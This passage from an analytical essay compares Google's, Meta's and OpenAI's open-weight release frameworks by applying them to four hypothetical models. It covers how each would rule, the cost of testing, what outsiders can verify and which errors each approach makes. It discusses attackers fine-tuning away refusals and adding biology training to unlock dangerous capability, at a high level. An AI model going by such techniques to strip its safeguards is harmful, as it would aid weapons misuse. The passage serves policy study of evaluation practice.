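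All four tests allow the release, and the scores suggest that this is the right decision. The tests would give different results if Pocket had learned more from its parent and scored, say, 65 after fine-tuning. It would then be over the threshold but still weaker than its parent, so it would fall outside Meta's 2026 definition unless Meta had already found an equally weak model dangerous. The same is true of any distilled model that scores from 60 to 74. OpenAI's framework covers any release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, so OpenAI would test the stronger Pocket and withhold it. Meta might still identify the danger through a voluntary assessment like the one it gave Glimmer, but Glimmer's model card reports no fine-tuning for harm.

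### Specialist, the weak model that knows biology

Google assumes that dangerous abilities follow general ability. That is false for Specialist, so Google's decision would depend on whether it tests the model on biology. Google tested Gemma 3's knowledge of weapons because that model had improved at science, but the Framework says only that Google "may" check a model that is not on the frontier. If Google tested Specialist on biology, it would probably find the danger and keep the weights private. If it used only general benchmarks, on which Specialist is far behind its open rivals, it would publish the weights.

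It is also unclear whether Meta's 2025 framework would apply to Specialist. Meta wrote it for "highly capable general-purpose" models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Specialist hardly fits that description, but it does exceed the most advanced models in biology. If the framework applied, Meta would have to withhold Specialist, which even as published gives a novice 11 points more than the best open model does.

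The 2026 definition mostly removes this doubt, because it counts a model as frontier AI if it is likely to beat Meta's existing models in any one risk area. Meta could still argue that Specialist is too weak to meet the definition's remaining requirement of "highly capable general-purpose" AI, but that would defeat the purpose of counting each area separately. If Specialist qualified, Meta would have to train it further in biology and would find that it scored 70. Meta could then publish it only with safeguards that still work after an attacker retrains the model, and nobody has a reliable safeguard of that kind.

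OpenAI would also withhold Specialist. Its biology training gives it a plausible chance of reaching the threshold, so the Preparedness Framework applies. OpenAI lists three ways to show that malicious users cannot do severe harm with a High model: its refusals are robust, monitoring catches misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. None of these would hold once OpenAI published the weights.

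### Follower, the model with a dangerous rival

Google's below-frontier argument requires a stronger open model to exist, and here one does. But a direct test of Follower's knowledge would show that it is dangerous, contradicting another of the argument's premises. Under the Framework, Google would then have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Google may take similar public models into account, but the Framework does not say that a rival's model is sufficient reason to publish. The text somewhat favours release but is not conclusive.

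Meta's 2025 rules favour release more clearly. In an uplift study, the control group could use the rival's model and would score 68, while the group with Follower would score 66. Read literally, Meta's requirement that an outcome be "net new" also excluded any catastrophe that a rival's published model already made possible. Meta closed this gap in 2026.

The rest of the 2026 text is less consistent. Follower could be a "material factor" in an attack even if the rival's model would have worked as well, which is a reason to withhold Follower. But in its section on chemical and biological weapons, Meta asks whether a release could cause a "material increase" in risk, and the control group in an uplift study may still use existing AI models. By those measures, Follower adds no risk. Meta does not explain which test should decide whether to release a model.

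OpenAI's rules are stricter here. OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's 2025 framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track, and one criterion is also called "net new". But OpenAI gave tools available in 2021 as its example of existing tools, and excluded frontier AI. It defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps novices compared with the tools of 2021, so a rival's model from after 2021 does not affect the comparison, and Follower still counts as High.

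OpenAI does allow an exception. If it can confirm that another developer has released a High model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements on three conditions:

1. OpenAI judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Follower could probably meet the first condition, since the rival's model is slightly more dangerous. OpenAI could easily meet the second but not the third, because attackers can train away the refusals of both models. Unless OpenAI found a more durable protection, it would have to withhold Follower.

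### Dormant, the model that fine-tuning makes dangerous

Dormant would pass every kind of test that Google has reported for Gemma, because it is weaker than the best open model, refuses dangerous requests and knows little hazardous biology. Google would publish it without finding out what fine-tuning could make it do. Wallace and colleagues had this sort of case in mind when they criticised developers for testing only the released version.

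Meta would probably have published Dormant in 2025 too. The model is not among the most advanced, so the framework may not have covered it. If it did, Meta would have had to assess how Dormant's "capabilities might be enhanced". Meta's examples of enhancements were outside tools, supporting software and automated AI research, so it probably did not have to fine-tune Dormant for harm, though the wording could also be read to include that.

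The 2026 framework covers Dormant because its training exceeded 10^26 operations. Meta would have to fine-tune it on biology before publishing the weights, would find that it scored 66, and would withhold it. The framework might not cover a smaller version trained with fewer operations. Before fine-tuning, that version would also be worse at biology than Meta's existing models, so Meta could conclude that it was not frontier AI. Meta would then have no duty to do the fine-tuning that reveals the danger.

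OpenAI would fine-tune Dormant whatever its size, because the framework calls for fine-tuning when a company plans to release weights. Dormant scores 66, higher than the hosted model that OpenAI had cleared, so OpenAI could not clear it by comparison as it did gpt-oss. It would have to compare Dormant directly with the threshold, which Dormant exceeds.

### The verdicts

"Release" in the table means the company's published rules would allow it to release the weights, whether or not that would be wise. The deciding premise follows each verdict.

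| Model | Google | Meta, 2025 | Meta, 2026 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket | **Release.** Stronger open models exist | **Release.** It is not among the most advanced models | **Release.** It is weaker than Meta's existing models | **Release.** It stays below the threshold after fine-tuning |
| Specialist | **Undetermined.** Google may skip the biology test | **Undetermined.** One strong field may not be enough for the framework to apply | **Do not release.** One strong risk area is enough | **Do not release.** It is above the threshold |
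| Follower | **Undetermined.** Google may count a rival's model but need not | **Release.** It adds nothing to the rival's model | **Undetermined.** The text uses two standards | **Do not release.** The baseline is the tools of 2021 |
| Dormant | **Release.** Google tests the model as published | **Release.** The rules do not name harmful fine-tuning | **Do not release.** Meta must fine-tune it first | **Do not release.** Fine-tuning takes it above the threshold |

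### What the tests cost

Google's test costs the least to run. A developer runs general benchmarks anyway to advertise its model, and a multiple-choice test of weapons knowledge takes little computing power. Most of the expense comes from testing Gemini, which Google would do even if it never published Gemma.

Meta's method also takes little work when a model fails the early tests, but much more when a model does well and Meta needs an uplift study. The cyberattack study of Llama 3 took 62 employees two hours each, or 124 hours of skilled work, not counting the work of building the simulated attacks and analysing the results. But the study was too small to confirm a 22% gain among novices. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many people and nearly 500 hours.

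For open weights, the 2026 framework adds the cost of training the model in each dangerous field. Meta has not published that cost, but OpenAI's paper gives some idea of it. Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker could spend a seven-figure sum on computing, so if OpenAI spent as much, the computing alone cost at least $1 million.

OpenAI also needed a lot of expert time. For TroubleshootingBench alone, scientists with PhDs wrote out more than 100 laboratory procedures, and Wallace and colleagues kept 52 of them. Twelve experts then took the test to provide a human score. A university or small start-up probably can't afford this much expert work.

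A smaller developer could do only the cheaper step, removing the model's refusals before testing it. That would catch Follower, whose score rises from 25 to 63, but not Dormant, whose score reaches only 36 until someone also trains it on biology.

### What an outsider could check

Anyone who downloads a model can repeat Google's general benchmarks and compare the results with those of other open models. Google has published no weapons-knowledge scores for Gemma, so they can't see the evidence behind Specialist's verdict.

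Meta's 2025 framework gave outsiders even less to check. It had no numerical limits, and Meta did not promise to publish a model's risk level. If Meta had released Specialist, nobody outside the company could have known whether Meta had tested it and found it safe or had decided the framework didn't apply.

The 2026 framework is much easier to check. An outsider could run the simple hacking challenges and see whether a model reached 75% within ten attempts. Meta also gives example limits for a model's behaviour, such as a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty. Its preparedness reports are supposed to include results for comparable models and describe how much time and effort the testers spent, though Meta may remove trade secrets. But Meta promises these reports only for frontier AI, so it would not have to publish one for Pocket.

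OpenAI published its method, its scores and a summary of the outside reviewers' advice. Outsiders still cannot repeat the whole test, because OpenAI has not released the fine-tuned models or its Tacit Knowledge questions. It disclosed an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, the 36.4% expert score, but not its full criteria for High in biology. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance.

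One advantage of open weights is that outsiders can fine-tune the model for harm themselves, usually more thoroughly than they could with a hosted model. But they can start only after the release, and someone has to pay for the training.

### Which mistakes each test makes

Google's test is more likely to lead to the release of a dangerous model than to the withholding of a safe one. It could miss the danger in Specialist because it relies on general ability, and it would miss the danger in Dormant because it does not include fine-tuning for harm. It would seldom block a harmless model, because even a model too strong for the below-frontier argument could pass the direct tests.

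Meta's 2025 standard has the same tendency. Its worst case is Follower, because once one company has published a dangerous model, the standard permits every other company to publish one.

Under either of Meta's standards, the result can also depend on whether the evidence must show that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. Suppose Specialist adds 11 points in an uplift study, with a margin of error of 15 points either way. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, it took the lack of a statistically significant gain as evidence of low risk, and by that reasoning it would release Specialist. In 2026 it rated Muse Spark high because it could not rule out a material contribution, and by that reasoning it would withhold Specialist. These approaches disagree more often when studies are less precise.

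Under its test, OpenAI is more likely to withhold a model that would do little harm. It would withhold Follower even though anyone could already download a slightly more dangerous model. OpenAI's actual evaluations also measure the model alone, so a model could score well and still be useless to a novice. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that for hacking, a poor score is strong evidence that a model lacks key skills, but a good score does not establish that it has High capability. Meta could also withhold Follower under its 2026 rules, depending on which of their two standards it applied.

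Withholding a safe model deprives people of its benefits, but the company can publish the weights later. It cannot undo the release of a dangerous model, so some bias towards withholding is reasonable for open weights.

Fine-tuning tests can still let a dangerous model through if the testers do not try hard enough. A skilled attacker can raise Dormant's score by 30 points, from 36 to 66. The company's own team has to achieve at least 24 of those points, or 80% of the gain, to find that the model reaches the threshold of 60. If the team achieved only 70%, it would measure a score of 57, and the company would publish the model.

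OpenAI accepts in its framework that any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", so it promises to watch for better techniques and reassess its tests when necessary. A worse result in a later test can lead to new safeguards on a hosted model, but it would come too late to change the copies of Dormant that people had already downloaded.
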